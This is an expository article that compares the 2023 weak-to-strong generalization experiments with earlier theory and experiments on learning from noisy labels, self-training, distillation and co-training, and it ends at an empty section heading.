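# Earlier research on imperfect labels that anticipated the 2023 weak-to-strong findings

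## The 2023 experiment and how its findings are compared with earlier work

Supervised machine learning fits a model to labeled examples, such as photographs paired with the names of the objects in them, or questions paired with a mark for the right answer. The labels usually contain mistakes because annotators get tired, automatic labeling rules fail in some cases, and models used to label data pass on their own errors. Researchers have studied what models learn from such labels for decades, and have repeatedly found that a model can become more accurate than the labels it learned from.

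In December 2023, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI reported an effect of this kind in large language models. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, they used a small model's predictions as training labels for a much larger one, and the larger model was usually more accurate than the small one. They coined the term "weak-to-strong generalization". Whether the effect was also new depends on the details of their experiment, because several older experiments are similar but differ in some important condition.

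A concern about AI safety motivated the 2023 experiment. Developers steer current language models mostly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's outputs and training reinforces the kind they rate highly. This works as long as people can tell good outputs from bad ones. Nobody can reliably rate a million lines of intricate code, for example, so a model more capable than its raters would learn from ratings with many mistakes in them. No such model was available to test, so the team used a small model in place of the human and a large model in place of the superhuman system.

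### One run, step by step

Every model in the experiment starts out *pretrained*, meaning it has already learned to predict text by training on a very large collection of it. *Finetuning* is a shorter round of training on one task. A run on a language task goes as follows.

1. Split the training data in half, and finetune a small pretrained model on the first half with the correct labels, the *ground truth*. This model is the *weak supervisor*.
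2. Have the supervisor predict the answers for the second half, which played no part in its training. Its predictions, mistakes included, are the *weak labels*.
3. Finetune a larger pretrained model, the *student*, on the second half, with the weak labels in place of the correct ones.
4. Finetune another copy of the large model on ground truth. Its accuracy is the *strong ceiling*, an estimate of what the large model can do on the task when nothing is wrong with its labels.

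All the models are then tested on the same examples and scored against ground truth. The training data is split in half so that the supervisor labels only examples it has not seen. On examples from its own training set, it would largely repeat the correct answers, and the student would get much more accurate labels than the supervisor could produce on new examples. For the same reason, the team kept related examples, such as several candidate answers to one question, in the same half.

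Burns and colleagues ran the experiment in three settings. The largest was a set of 22 language datasets on ethics, commonsense reasoning, sentiment and similar subjects, all converted to yes-or-no questions with the two answers about equally common, so that guessing scores 50%. The weak labels in this setting were probabilities, such as 0.8 for yes, rather than yes-or-no answers. In chess, the model had to produce the best first move in a puzzle. The supervisor trained on 50,000 puzzles and labeled another 50,000 with the move it rated most likely. The last setting was reward modeling for ChatGPT, in which a model predicts which of two responses a human rater preferred. Reward models are used in reinforcement learning from human feedback, so this setting is closest to the problem the team cared about.

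The models all came from the GPT-4 family, sharing GPT-4's general architecture and training data, and spanned seven orders of magnitude in pretraining compute. Phrases like "GPT-2-level supervisor" describe a model's level of ability, and the series does not include GPT-2 itself.

The baseline throughout is *naive finetuning*, which means training the student on the weak labels with the ordinary loss and no attempt to correct for errors. On the language tasks, the team stopped training when the student's agreement with held-out weak labels peaked, while the chess and reward-modeling runs went on for a fixed number of passes through the data. Stopping early is a standard remedy for bad labels, so the language baseline already included mild protection against them.

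A student trained on weak labels might be expected to do no better than its supervisor, because the loss penalizes every departure from those labels, even where the labels are wrong. OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), the public announcement of the work, describes the naive expectation that the strong model may simply learn all of the weak one's errors. Burns and colleagues add that with unlimited data, fitting the weak labels should produce a perfect copy of the supervisor. They hoped for better because of pretraining. If the large model can already represent the task, the weak labels only have to indicate which task is wanted, and labels that are right most of the time might be enough for that.

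### Performance gap recovered

To put the outcome on one scale, the team defined *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student accuracy} - \text{supervisor accuracy}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{supervisor accuracy}}$$

Suppose a supervisor scores 60%, the student trained on its labels scores 70%, and the same large model trained on ground truth scores 80%. The student has gained 10 of a possible 20 points, so PGR is 0.5, or 50%. PGR is 1 if the student matches the model trained on ground truth, 0 if it only matches its supervisor, and negative if it does worse than its supervisor.

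A perfect copy of the supervisor therefore has a PGR of exactly 0. EleutherAI, a research group that repeated the experiment on openly available models, points out that this kind of copying differs from overfitting to individual data points, since PGR comes from a separate test set. Comparing the experiment with the older literature requires this distinction. A network *memorizes* when it fits particular training examples whose wrong labels follow no rule. A student that copies its supervisor makes the supervisor's kind of mistake on examples neither of them has seen.

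One weakness of PGR, as a ratio, is that a student can gain more accuracy than another and still have a lower PGR. This happened in a side experiment with image classifiers, in which Burns and colleagues trained two students on labels from AlexNet, an old network with 56.6% accuracy. One student reached 60.7% against a ceiling of 63.7%, for a PGR of 57.8%. The other gained more, reaching 64.2%, but its PGR was only 41.5% because its ceiling was much higher, at 74.9%.

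PGR can also become nearly meaningless when the gap between supervisor and ceiling is narrow. In one comparison in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025), that gap was only about 1.6 points. Naive finetuning scored half a point above the supervisor, which gave a PGR of 31%, while a method that combined three supervisors scored three and a half points below it, which gave a PGR of −218%.

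The main difficulty in comparing the 2023 results with older work is the denominator of PGR. A paper that never trained its student on clean labels has no ceiling, so PGR can't be calculated, however much more accurate the student was than its labels. Such a paper can still show whether the student was more accurate than its labels, which most of the argument about precedent concerns, but it can't show how the size of the effect compares with that in 2023.

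### What naive finetuning achieved

PGR was positive almost everywhere, across nearly all pairs of supervisor and student. Its size varied a good deal from one setting to another.

On the language datasets, students recovered a median of more than 20% of the performance gap (PGR), even when the supervisor was very weak and many orders of magnitude separated the two models. Median PGR rose with the size of both the supervisor and the student, and was often above 50% for the largest students. The increase with student size is the most encouraging pattern in the paper, because the intended application involves a very large gap between supervisor and student.

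*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* gives two different recovery figures for this setting. The introduction says "about half" is recovered when a GPT-2-level model supervises GPT-4, but the results give a median of about 25% for the smallest supervisor with the largest student. These appear to be the same pairing, because Burns and colleagues report the same improvement, to nearly 80% with a modified loss, for both. Both figures remain in the version revised for the International Conference on Machine Learning (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2024). The 25% figure is safer to use for the widest gap between supervisor and student.

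On the chess puzzles, by contrast, PGR was near zero with the smallest supervisors, and a larger student's accuracy stayed flat while the ceiling rose. When the gap between supervisor and student was small, PGR could exceed 40%. For any given supervisor, PGR fell as the student grew, the reverse of the language result. The appendix also compares students with their own accuracy before finetuning, which PGR does not measure. The pretraining data included chess games, so the large models could already solve some puzzles. After finetuning on labels from much weaker supervisors, some students were more accurate than their supervisors but less accurate than they had been before finetuning.

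In reward modeling, students usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%, even when supervisor and student were close in size. The team concluded that feedback from human raters, used naively, would probably scale poorly to superhuman models.

The basic effect does not depend on OpenAI's private models. EleutherAI used Qwen1.5 0.5B as supervisor and Llama 3 8B as student, and found positive PGR on 21 language datasets. On four more, every model was close to perfect, so there was no performance gap to recover. EleutherAI's default training was slightly less naive than the original because it added a confidence term, but EleutherAI found only weak evidence that the term made a difference at that scale.

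Preference data has stayed hard for simple methods. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), report that two of them spent seven days tuning four existing methods on a chat preference dataset, using Qwen models of 0.5 and 4 billion parameters, and reached a PGR of only 0.23. A group of AI agents then searched for better methods and reached 0.97 in five days. The winning methods were very different from naive finetuning, and when Wen and colleagues applied one of the best to a production-scale model, the gain was within the noise. The 0.97 therefore shows what can be built for one dataset, and leaves the 2023 baseline largely unchanged.

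### The findings to be matched

Beyond the headline, the 2023 work contains several separate claims, and they do not all have the same ancestry. Seven of them have a plausible counterpart in older research:

1. Students finetuned on weak labels are usually more accurate than their supervisors.
2. Students overfit to the weak labels when the gap is large, and would score higher if training stopped at a better moment.
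3. Larger students reproduce fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller students do.
4. Labels of equal accuracy lead to different results depending on the type of error in them.
5. In chess, passing the labels up through models of intermediate size works better than one big step.
6. On language tasks, a *confidence loss*, which mixes the weak labels with the student's own firm predictions, raises PGR when the gap is large.
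7. In reward modeling, extra unsupervised finetuning on the text of the task raises PGR.

The chess result with intermediate models came from three rounds of *bootstrapping*. The smallest model labeled puzzles for a somewhat larger one, which labeled new puzzles for the next, and so on up to the final student. Accuracy kept rising where it had leveled off with naive training. In preliminary tests, bootstrapping brought only small gains on language tasks and none in reward modeling. This makes sense, since chess was the setting in which large steps in model size did worse than small ones.

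For the reward-modeling result, the team first trained the large model to predict the text of the conversations, including both good and bad responses, without any information on which response the raters had preferred. PGR rose by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points, measured against a ceiling model that had received the same extra training. Burns and colleagues note that people or stronger models may have written some of the responses, so the text could have leaked information that a weak supervisor would not have been able to provide.

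### The older fields

Four lines of research bear on these findings. They grew up with different aims, and their vocabularies hide how much they share.

Research on *noisy labels* studies how to train an accurate model when some labels are wrong. The simplest case is *random label noise*, in which labels flip by chance, regardless of the example's content. In *instance-dependent label noise*, the errors depend on the example, as when a labeler misreads every sentence that contains a double negative, so a model can learn to predict them. Burns and colleagues classify their own weak labels as instance-dependent and describe them as much harder to deal with than uniform random noise.

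In *self-training*, a model labels data, and then the same model or a fresh copy of it trains on those labels. Researchers usually do this to make use of many unlabeled examples when only a few have human labels.

*Distillation* trains one model on the predictions of another. Usually a large, accurate teacher trains a small student that takes less compute to run, which is the reverse of the 2023 experiment. According to *Deep Probabilistic Supervision for Image Classification* (2025), Hinton and colleagues introduced the technique in 2015 to compress models, and Furlanello and colleagues showed in 2018 that a student with the same architecture as its teacher could generalize better than the teacher. They called such students born-again networks.

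*Labeling by rules* replaces annotators with short programs. A rule might mark any review containing the word "refund" as negative. Each rule is often wrong, so a statistical procedure combines the rules' outputs into labels, and a model trains on those labels. This approach is also called data programming, and *Recent advances in weakly supervised learning* (2026), a survey of the wider field, still lists the paper that introduced the term. The student model is in much the same situation as in the 2023 experiment, although its supervisor is a set of rules rather than another model.

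Recent theory has started to treat some of these as one subject. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) analyzes born-again training as the limiting case of the weak-to-strong setup, where the student no longer has a capacity advantage. *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts* (2026) cites the 2023 experiment together with the older distillation work. The connection may have been less clear in 2023 than in 2026, though, and neither paper settles what anyone had shown before 2023.

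### Grades of precedent, and the separate matter of credit

An earlier work is a *direct precedent* for one of the seven findings if it reports the same result and meets every condition essential to the 2023 claim. It is a *partial precedent* if it reports the effect or the method but lacks an essential condition. *No precedent found* means only that a search found none. One may still exist, because these literatures are large and a result can appear in an appendix under an unexpected name.

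The comparison depends on which conditions of the 2023 experiment are treated as essential. If finetuning GPT-4 is one of them, no earlier work can be a precedent, because nobody had done that before 2023. If too few conditions are kept, any case of a model outperforming its labels counts as a precedent, and nothing in the 2023 paper is new. A workable test is to treat a condition as essential only if removing it would change the claim or the reason for finding it surprising. Using the GPT-4 family is not essential by this test, since EleutherAI got the same effect with other models.

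Four conditions apply when comparing earlier work with the first finding. The student is more capable than its supervisor, it starts from pretraining, it sees no ground truth, and the label errors come from the supervisor's limited ability, so a student could in principle learn them. Burns and colleagues make most of these distinctions themselves. They cite Furlanello and colleagues and a 2020 paper by Xie and colleagues as cases where the student was at least as capable as the teacher, but point out that those students started from random weights and had access to ground truth labels. By that description, both are partial precedents.

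A precedent for the claim about types of error must compare sets of labels that are equally accurate but contain different errors. The student's relative size hardly matters for that claim, but a precedent for the claim that larger students copy fewer errors must test students of different sizes.

Whether Burns and colleagues credited an earlier paper is a separate question. They may have cited it for the result at issue, for something else, for both, or not at all. Their survey of related work cites a 2021 study of distillation by Stanton and colleagues as one of several references for the general technique. Later, where they report that larger students copy fewer errors, they cite it again, alongside Furlanello and colleagues, for the related observation that it is surprisingly hard to fit one model to another's predictions, even when it has capacity to spare. Only the later citation indicates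 that part of the finding had been seen before.

Rediscovery means arriving at a known result without knowing that it is known, and presenting it as new. People tend to confuse this with taking a known method, citing its source and trying it in a new setting. The confidence loss is the clearest example of the latter. Burns and colleagues call it closely related to a method that Grandvalet and Bengio published in 2004, and they rewrite the loss's formula to show its similarity to a 2014 technique for noisy labels. Reusing a cited method in this way is ordinary research, and any novelty lies in how well the method worked on very large pretrained students.

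A missing citation does not prove that authors were unaware of a result, or change whether the result came first. It matters most when authors express surprise. In 2023 Burns and colleagues wrote of students outperforming their supervisors that "it is not obvious why this should happen at all". They dropped the remark from the corresponding paragraph of the 2024 version.

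## Proofs that a learner can be more accurate than its labels

A student can be more accurate than its weak labels only if it disagrees with them, mostly where they are wrong. Several proofs from before 2023 show how this can happen. They make different assumptions about the label errors, and some of these assumptions match the 2023 experiment much more closely than others.

### Scattered errors and errors with a pattern

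Suppose that each label in a dataset has a 30% chance of being wrong, independently of all the others. Take eleven examples so similar that they must share one correct answer, and answer with the majority of their labels. This goes wrong only if six or more of the eleven labels are wrong, so the majority is right with probability

$$\sum_{k=0}^{5}\binom{11}{k}(0.3)^k(0.7)^{11-k}\approx 0.92$$

The labels are only 70% accurate, but the vote is 92% accurate, even though nobody knows whether any particular label is correct. With 101 similar examples, the vote is more than 99.99% accurate.

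Now suppose that 30% of the labels are wrong because the labeler misreads every sentence with a double negative, and makes no other mistakes. Eleven near-identical sentences then have labels that are either all correct or all wrong. The vote is always unanimous, so it corrects no errors, and accuracy stays at 70% however much data there is.

A weak model's errors are messier than this, but they are closer to the errors on double negatives than to random ones. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) point out in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that a supervisor is a fixed function of its input, so chance plays no part in whether it labels a given example correctly. They doubt that even "instance-dependent noise", the term Burns and colleagues used for their weak labels, is an appropriate description.

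### Random flips

*Learning From Noisy Examples* (Angluin and Laird, 1988) proved a general result for random label errors. The learner chooses among $N$ yes-or-no rules, one of which is correct. Examples come from a fixed distribution, and each label is wrong with the same probability $\eta$, which must be below one half. The learner picks the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels. For any positive $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, given enough examples, the chosen rule will be wrong on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of new inputs, with probability at least $1-\delta$.

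The proof compares how often different rules disagree with the noisy labels. Take a rule that gives the wrong answer on a fraction $d$ of inputs. It disagrees with a label either when the rule is wrong and the label right, or when the rule is right and the label wrong. The total rate of disagreement is

$$d(1-\eta)+(1-d)\eta=\eta+d(1-2\eta)$$

For the correct rule, $d$ is zero and the rate is $\eta$. Any rule that errs on some inputs has a higher rate. With 30% noise, the correct rule disagrees with 30% of the labels, and a rule that errs on 10% of inputs disagrees with 34%. Noise narrows the difference between good and bad rules but never reverses their order, so a large enough sample will show which is better.

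A standard bound on how far sample averages stray from their true values then gives a sufficient number of examples:

$$m\ge\frac{2}{\varepsilon^2(1-2\eta)^2}\ln\frac{2N}{\delta}$$

For 1,000 candidate rules, 30% noise, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, this comes to about 13,200 examples, compared with about 100 for clean labels. Noise here greatly increases the number of examples needed but does not limit the final accuracy.

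*Randomized Hypotheses and Minimum Disagreement Hypothesis for Learning with Noise* extends the result from finite lists of candidate rules to any class of rules with finite VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the class is. Computation is a bigger obstacle, because Angluin and Laird showed that finding the rule with the fewest disagreements with the labels is intractable in general, although they gave an efficient method for one important class of logical formulas.

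They also contrast their setting with one in which an adversary may choose the errors. They report that Kearns and Li had shown that, in that setting, no algorithm can succeed on a very wide class of problems if the rate of errors is as high as the error the learner is allowed, so the learner can't be guaranteed to be more accurate than its labels. A weak supervisor's errors are neither random nor chosen by an adversary, so neither result applies to it directly.

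The 1988 argument also may not apply to the 2023 experiment, because it relies on the fact that no candidate rule can match random flips in the labels. A large model may be flexible enough to match a small model's errors, and the rule that disagrees least often with the labels would then be a perfect copy of the supervisor.

### Random errors that pass through another model

Some of a supervisor's errors may still be accidental, because it learned from a limited number of examples or from noisy labels of its own. Research on self-distillation covers this case: the teacher trains on noisy labels, and the student has the same architecture as the teacher, as in born-again networks.

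Das and Sanghavi (2023), in *Understanding Self-Distillation in the Presence of Label Noise*, worked out what happens in linear regression with a penalty $\lambda$ on large weights. If the student trains only on the teacher's predictions, its solution is the teacher's solution with each component multiplied by

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+\lambda}$$

where $\sigma^2$ measures how much the data vary in that component's direction. Where $\sigma^2$ is nine times $\lambda$, the student keeps 90% of the component. Where they are equal, it keeps half. So the student shrinks most in the directions where the data vary least, and these are also the directions in which label noise is largest relative to the signal. Some of the signal goes too, so the student gains only if the noise it removes outweighs the signal it loses.

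The student can also train on a mixture of the teacher's predictions, with weight $\xi$, and the original noisy labels, with weight $1-\xi$. Das and Sanghavi found that when the noise is heavy, the best $\xi$ can be greater than 1. The original labels then get a negative weight, so the student trains partly against them. Setting $\xi$ above 1 also worked in practice on several classification datasets with 30% or 50% of the labels corrupted. For classification with randomly flipped labels, they proved that the student is more accurate than its teacher over a certain range of flip rates. They believed this was the first such proof for cross-entropy, the usual classification loss.

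*What Makes a Strong Model?* traces the gains in both self-distillation and weak-to-strong learning to a similar kind of filtering. It also studies linear regression, but with models trained by stochastic gradient descent, the step-by-step procedure used to train neural networks. The student's error has three parts: a mismatch between what the two models can represent, noise passed on by the teacher, and error from the student's own training. The gain comes from reducing the noise passed on by the teacher, an effect the paper calls "spectral denoising".

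By this account, the student approaches what its teacher would have been after ideal training. This could explain some of what Burns and colleagues saw, since their supervisors were small models finetuned on limited data. It does not explain how a student could correct mistakes that its supervisor would make even after ideal training.

### Errors that depend on the example

In *Learning from Weak Teachers*, Urner, Ben David and Shamir (2012) studied teachers that are likely to be right in regions where all examples have the same label, but less reliable near the boundaries between classes. A small model's errors could plausibly follow this pattern. Their learner can also ask for the correct label of any example it chooses, and they proved that, under certain conditions on the data, the weak labels reduce the number of correct labels it needs. The 2023 student had no correct labels, so the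 two results are about different problems.

In 1998, Blum and Mitchell introduced *co-training*, a way of dealing with systematic errors. It requires two separate descriptions, or "views", of each example, either of which is enough to determine the answer. *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of finding a webpage's topic from the links that point to it or from the words on it. Blum and Mitchell's analysis assumes that the two views are independent once the true topic is fixed.

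A classifier that uses only the links may err systematically, for instance on every page that a certain directory links to. But under the independence assumption, among pages with the same true topic, the words don't help predict which ones the classifier gets wrong. To a student that uses only the words, these errors look random, and it can average them out much as in the 1988 proof. Whether an error is systematic therefore depends partly on what information the student has. A large model represents text differently from a small one, which might make some of the small model's errors hard for it to copy, though nothing guarantees the kind of independence that co-training assumes.

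### Expansion, or how correct neighbors outvote wrong ones

Real views are seldom independent. In 2004, Balcan, Blum and Yang replaced independence with a weaker assumption called *expansion*. Wei and colleagues point out that this analysis still required every confident weak label to be correct. They removed that requirement and applied expansion to self-training with deep networks.

They count two examples as neighbors if small changes, such as the standard edits that researchers use to multiply training images, can bring them close together. A class expands if every small group of its examples has a neighborhood considerably larger than the group itself. In symbols, for every set $V$ that makes up at most a fraction $a$ of class $i$,

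$$P_i(\mathcal{N}(V))\ge\min\{c\,P_i(V),\,1\}$$

Here $P_i$ is the share of the class that a set contains, $\mathcal{N}(V)$ is the set of neighbors of examples in $V$, and $c > 1$ is the expansion factor.

If the supervisor mislabels 10% of a class and $c$ is 5, the neighborhood of the mislabeled examples covers at least half the class. That neighborhood can include the mislabeled examples themselves, so at least 40% of the class consists of their correctly labeled neighbors. The student trains on the weak labels with an added penalty for giving neighbors different answers. If it copies the errors, it incurs the penalty along the border between wrong and right answers. Spreading the wrong answer to the neighbors would avoid the penalty but contradict the labels on at least 40% of the class. Giving the right answer everywhere also avoids the penalty and contradicts the labels on only 10%.

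The theorem turns this into a bound on the student's error. It requires the supervisor to be wrong on less than a third of every class, and $c$ to be greater than 3:

$$\text{student error}\le\frac{2}{c-1}\,(\text{supervisor error})+\frac{2c}{c-1}\,\mu$$

where $\mu$ is the share of examples with a neighbor in a different class. With a supervisor error of 10%, $c=5$ and $\mu=0.5\%$, the student's error is at most 6.25%.

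Unlike the 1988 proof, this one allows errors that follow a pattern, provided the mislabeled examples have enough correctly labeled neighbors. For example, a supervisor might mislabel a sentence with a double negative but correctly label a plain paraphrase of it. But the condition is hard to meet when there are many errors. If 30% of a class has wrong labels, the neighborhood of those examples must cover more than 90% of the class.

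The condition is also not necessary for a gain. In the image experiment of Burns and colleagues, the AlexNet supervisor was wrong on 43% of the images, which is outside the theorem's range, and both students still beat it. Their naive finetuning also had no penalty for inconsistent answers, so the theorem can explain the 2023 result only if the large model is consistent between neighbors without such a penalty.

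Expansion is also hard to verify, because it concerns all the examples that could occur, and the examples in a training set are usually too far apart to be neighbors. Wei and colleagues instead searched all the images that a generative model could produce. For typical misclassified images, they found correctly classified neighbors that were much closer than any image in a training set of 100,000. This makes the assumption plausible, at least for generated images.

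### Expansion with a pretrained student

Lang and colleagues brought expansion to the setting of the 2023 experiment. In their version, the correctly labeled examples must have enough neighbors among the incorrectly labeled ones. Leaving aside examples on which the student answers its neighbors inconsistently, and subject to limits on the student's disagreement with the labels, their bound for a class is

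$$\text{student error}\le\text{disagreement with the weak labels}+\alpha\left(1-\tfrac{3}{2}c\right)$$

where $\alpha$ is the supervisor's error rate. Without expansion, the last term would be just $\alpha$, because in the worst case the student is wrong wherever it departs from the labels and also wherever the labels are wrong. With enough expansion and a student that fits the labels well, the bound falls below $\alpha$, and the student must be better than its supervisor.

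Lang and colleagues say that their results generalize and connect earlier ones from co-training, self-training and related fields. Blum and Mitchell's co-training bound is a special case. The link with self-training is looser, because the bound for correcting wrong labels differs from Wei and colleagues' 2020 bound. However, Lang and colleagues also show how to extend the 2020 result to students that agree with most of their neighbors rather than all.

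They tested the theory on film reviews from the website IMDb, with a crude rule as supervisor. The rule labels a review positive if "incredible" occurs more often than "horrible", labels it negative if the reverse is true, and leaves ties unlabeled. A student that only counts words can copy this rule perfectly by putting all its weight on those two words, and then it is no more accurate than the rule. The student in the experiment could not reproduce the rule exactly. It was a linear classifier on top of SentenceBERT, a pretrained model that turns a text into a list of numbers reflecting its meaning.

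| Reviews with a weak label | Measured expansion | Weak-label error | Bound on student error | Student error (worst of five runs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.85 | 11% | 5% | 4% |
| Positive | 0.50 | 33% | 37% | 35% |

The bound correctly predicted an improvement on negative reviews and none on positive ones. The student also did much better than guessing on reviews that the rule left unlabeled, with error rates of 16% on negative reviews and 29% on positive ones. These results are encouraging, but they come from one small dataset, and the heuristic search used to estimate expansion could have missed sets with lower expansion.

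Theory about labeling by rules had not predicted any of this. Lang and colleagues applied an error bound published in 2020 to an idealized version of their two-word rule and found that the bound always allows the student a higher error rate than the labels. When 20% of the labels are wrong, it allows the student to be wrong up to 64% of the time. Practitioners in that field had trained many students that were more accurate than their rules, but their theory mostly concerned how to combine the rules.

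### The gain as a distance

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, need neither neighbors nor random errors. They consider the prediction of numbers and measure the distance between two functions by the average squared difference of their outputs. The distance between the trained student and its weak labels is the *misfit*. Their main result is

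$$\text{student error}\le\text{supervisor error}-\text{misfit}$$

If the supervisor's error is 1.0 and the misfit is 0.4, the student's error is at most 0.6.

The proof treats the functions the student could learn as a region of space and the supervisor as a point outside it. Training finds the point in the region nearest to the supervisor. A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. If the region is convex and contains the correct function, the lines from the student to the supervisor and to the correct function meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. By the Pythagorean theorem, the squared distance from the supervisor to the correct function is then at least the sum of the other two squared distances, so the student is closer to the correct function than the supervisor is.

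Convexity holds if finetuning changes only the last, linear layer of a network. It generally fails if finetuning changes all the weights, because a single network usually can't produce the average of the outputs of two networks of the same shape. The second assumption is easier to relax, and Charikar and colleagues prove a version of the theorem with extra error terms for a student that can only approximate the correct function. The misfit can still be zero, because a student flexible enough to match the supervisor exactly will do so, and the theorem then doesn't guarantee any improvement.

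Measuring the misfit doesn't require ground truth, so where the assumptions hold, the result guarantees a minimum improvement even on questions that no one can answer reliably. In experiments on synthetic and real data, the actual gain was close to the misfit. The experiments also showed that with few training samples, a less expressive model could learn the better representation and so count as the "strong" one.

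This is compatible with the bound of Lang and colleagues, even though disagreement with the labels weakens their guarantee, because both results concern a student that has fitted the labels as well as it can within some constraint, either convexity or consistency between neighbors. When the constraint forces the student to disagree with the labels, it tends to disagree where the supervisor is wrong, but there is no reason to expect this when the disagreement comes from poor training.

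Charikar and colleagues call their insight closely related to existing theory that bounds a classifier's error through its disagreement with other classifiers, citing work from 2001, 2017 and 2019. They credit Burns and colleagues with showing experimentally that the student's gain grows with its disagreement with the supervisor.

### What this means for the 2023 result

A proof can show that a student will be more accurate than its labels if certain assumptions hold, but whether they hold for a large language model has to be measured. The SentenceBERT experiment is a small attempt to do this. *What Makes a Strong Model?* offers an indirect argument, citing evidence that finetuning a language model behaves approximately like a form of linear regression. We can't tell from the 2023 gains which explanation is right, because random errors that average out, correct neighbors and a convex set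 of functions all make a student better than its supervisor. The explanations differ on when the gain should disappear.

The general claim that a student can be more accurate than its labels has a direct precedent in Angluin and Laird, who proved it for random errors 35 years before the OpenAI paper. The proofs are partial precedents for the first 2023 finding, which has four conditions. The closest is by Wei and colleagues. Their student sees no ground truth and its supervisor's errors may be systematic, but the theorem requires a consistency penalty and does not involve pretraining or a student more capable than its supervisor. Das and Sanghavi proved that a student can outperform another model trained on the same task, but the two models have equal capacity and the noise is random.

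Practitioners already knew that self-training often improves on the model that supplied the labels, and Wei and colleagues presented their theorem as an explanation. Lang and colleagues trace the observation that a student can outperform its teacher back to at least 2006, in work by Buciluă and colleagues on compressing models. When Burns and colleagues expressed surprise at the effect, there were already several possible theoretical explanations, but none had been worked out for a large pretrained model learning from a small one.

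## Measurements of how readily networks learn wrong labels

Long before the OpenAI paper, researchers deliberately corrupted the labels in standard image datasets to see how readily networks would learn the wrong ones.

### Labels that mean nothing

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, took the extreme case. They replaced every label in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, with a random one, and trained ordinary networks on the result without adjusting any settings. Nothing connected the images to the labels, so a network could fit them only by memorizing. The networks did this almost perfectly, as these results without any measures against overfitting show:

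| Network | Parameters | Fit to random training labels | Test accuracy after random labels | Test accuracy after true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1.65 million | 100% | 9.8% | 85.8% |
| Small AlexNet | 1.39 million | 99.8% | 9.9% | 76.1% |
| Three hidden layers | 1.74 million | 100% | 10.5% | 52.4% |
| One hidden layer | 1.21 million | 99.3% | 10.6% | 50.5% |

Random guessing would score 10% here. Fitting random labels took longer than fitting true ones, but only by a small constant factor. On ImageNet, which has about a million images in 1,000 categories, a larger network matched 95.2% of the random labels. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with $2n+d$ parameters can fit any labeling of $n$ examples, each described by $d$ numbers. For 50,000 examples of 3,000 numbers each, that is 103,000 parameters, less than a tenth as many as the smallest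 network in the table has.

When the team corrupted only some of the labels, the networks still fitted the whole training set, and test error rose steadily toward 90% as the share of corrupted labels grew. Every corrupted label also replaced a correct one, so we can't tell how much of the increase came from fitting noise and how much from having fewer correct examples. The experiment also doesn't show whether larger networks fit noise more readily, because the four networks differ more in design than in size and all of them were big enough to memorize the whole training set.

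The result has held up. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still describes it as puzzling that networks able to fit random labels perform so well when trained on true ones, and it notes that the usual measures against overfitting mostly fail to stop them from fitting random labels.

### Patterns first, noise later

Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, doubted that networks learn real data by brute-force memorization. They replaced 20% to 80% of the training labels in CIFAR-10 and MNIST (handwritten digits) with random ones and tracked accuracy on clean validation images during training. Accuracy peaked before the network had fitted most of its training labels, then fell as it fitted the rest. The network had learned general patterns first and memorized the wrong labels afterwards.

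They supported this interpretation by measuring how convoluted the network's decision boundaries were. For each validation image, they searched for an imperceptible change that would alter the network's answer. The share of images for which they found one rose sharply as the network moved from fitting patterns to fitting noise.

Larger networks did fit noise more readily in one of their tests, where adding hidden units reduced the training time needed to fit a dataset, and reduced it more when part of the data was noise. (The noise was meaningless images rather than wrong labels.) Yet this did not make larger networks less accurate. On MNIST, networks trained with noisy examples needed more capacity to reach their best validation accuracy than networks trained on clean data. With random labels on CIFAR-10, the team saw no relationship between capacity and validation accuracy. They suggest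 that a larger network can fit the noise without interfering with what it has learned from the real data.

### A hundred random labels for every clean one

Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, kept all their correctly labeled examples and added up to 100 randomly labeled ones for each, to separate the harm done by wrong labels from the harm of losing correct ones. On MNIST, a four-layer convolutional network still scored 91% with 100 random labels for each clean one. A random label for a digit is right a tenth of the time, so 11 of every 101 training labels were correct, compared with 10.1 if all of them had been random. On CIFAR-10, a 101-layer network scored 85% with ten random labels for each clean one.

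Larger networks tended to lose less accuracy when trained on wrong labels. At the highest noise level on MNIST, the accuracy of a perceptron, which has no hidden layers, fell to about 40%, while the accuracy of networks with hidden layers declined more slowly. The networks differed in design as well as size, since convolutional networks are built for images, but the comparison gives no sign that size makes noise more harmful.

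The design of the experiment helps explain these scores. The added examples were mostly the same images again with new labels. No network can match a hundred conflicting labels for one image, so the best it can do is predict how often each label occurs. The correct label occurs slightly more often than any other, so it gets the highest probability. Noisy labels on new images gave nearly identical results, so repeating the images was not essential. To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, the networks needed about 2,000 clean labels when noisy ones outnumbered them 10 to 1, and about 10,000 at 50 to 1.

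Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, later proved a limiting version of this. Suppose there are $K$ classes and the errors are spread evenly over the wrong ones. Certain networks then approach the best possible accuracy as the data grows, provided the error rate is below

$$\frac{K-1}{K}$$

Below this threshold, the correct label is still the most common one. The threshold for ten classes is 90%, and the noisiest MNIST experiment, with about 89% of its labels wrong, is just below it.

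In all of the 2017 experiments on massive label noise, wrong labels depended at most on the image's true class. A weak supervisor's errors depend on the particular example, which is the main reason to be cautious when comparing these experiments with weak supervision.

### Model size and the peak in test error

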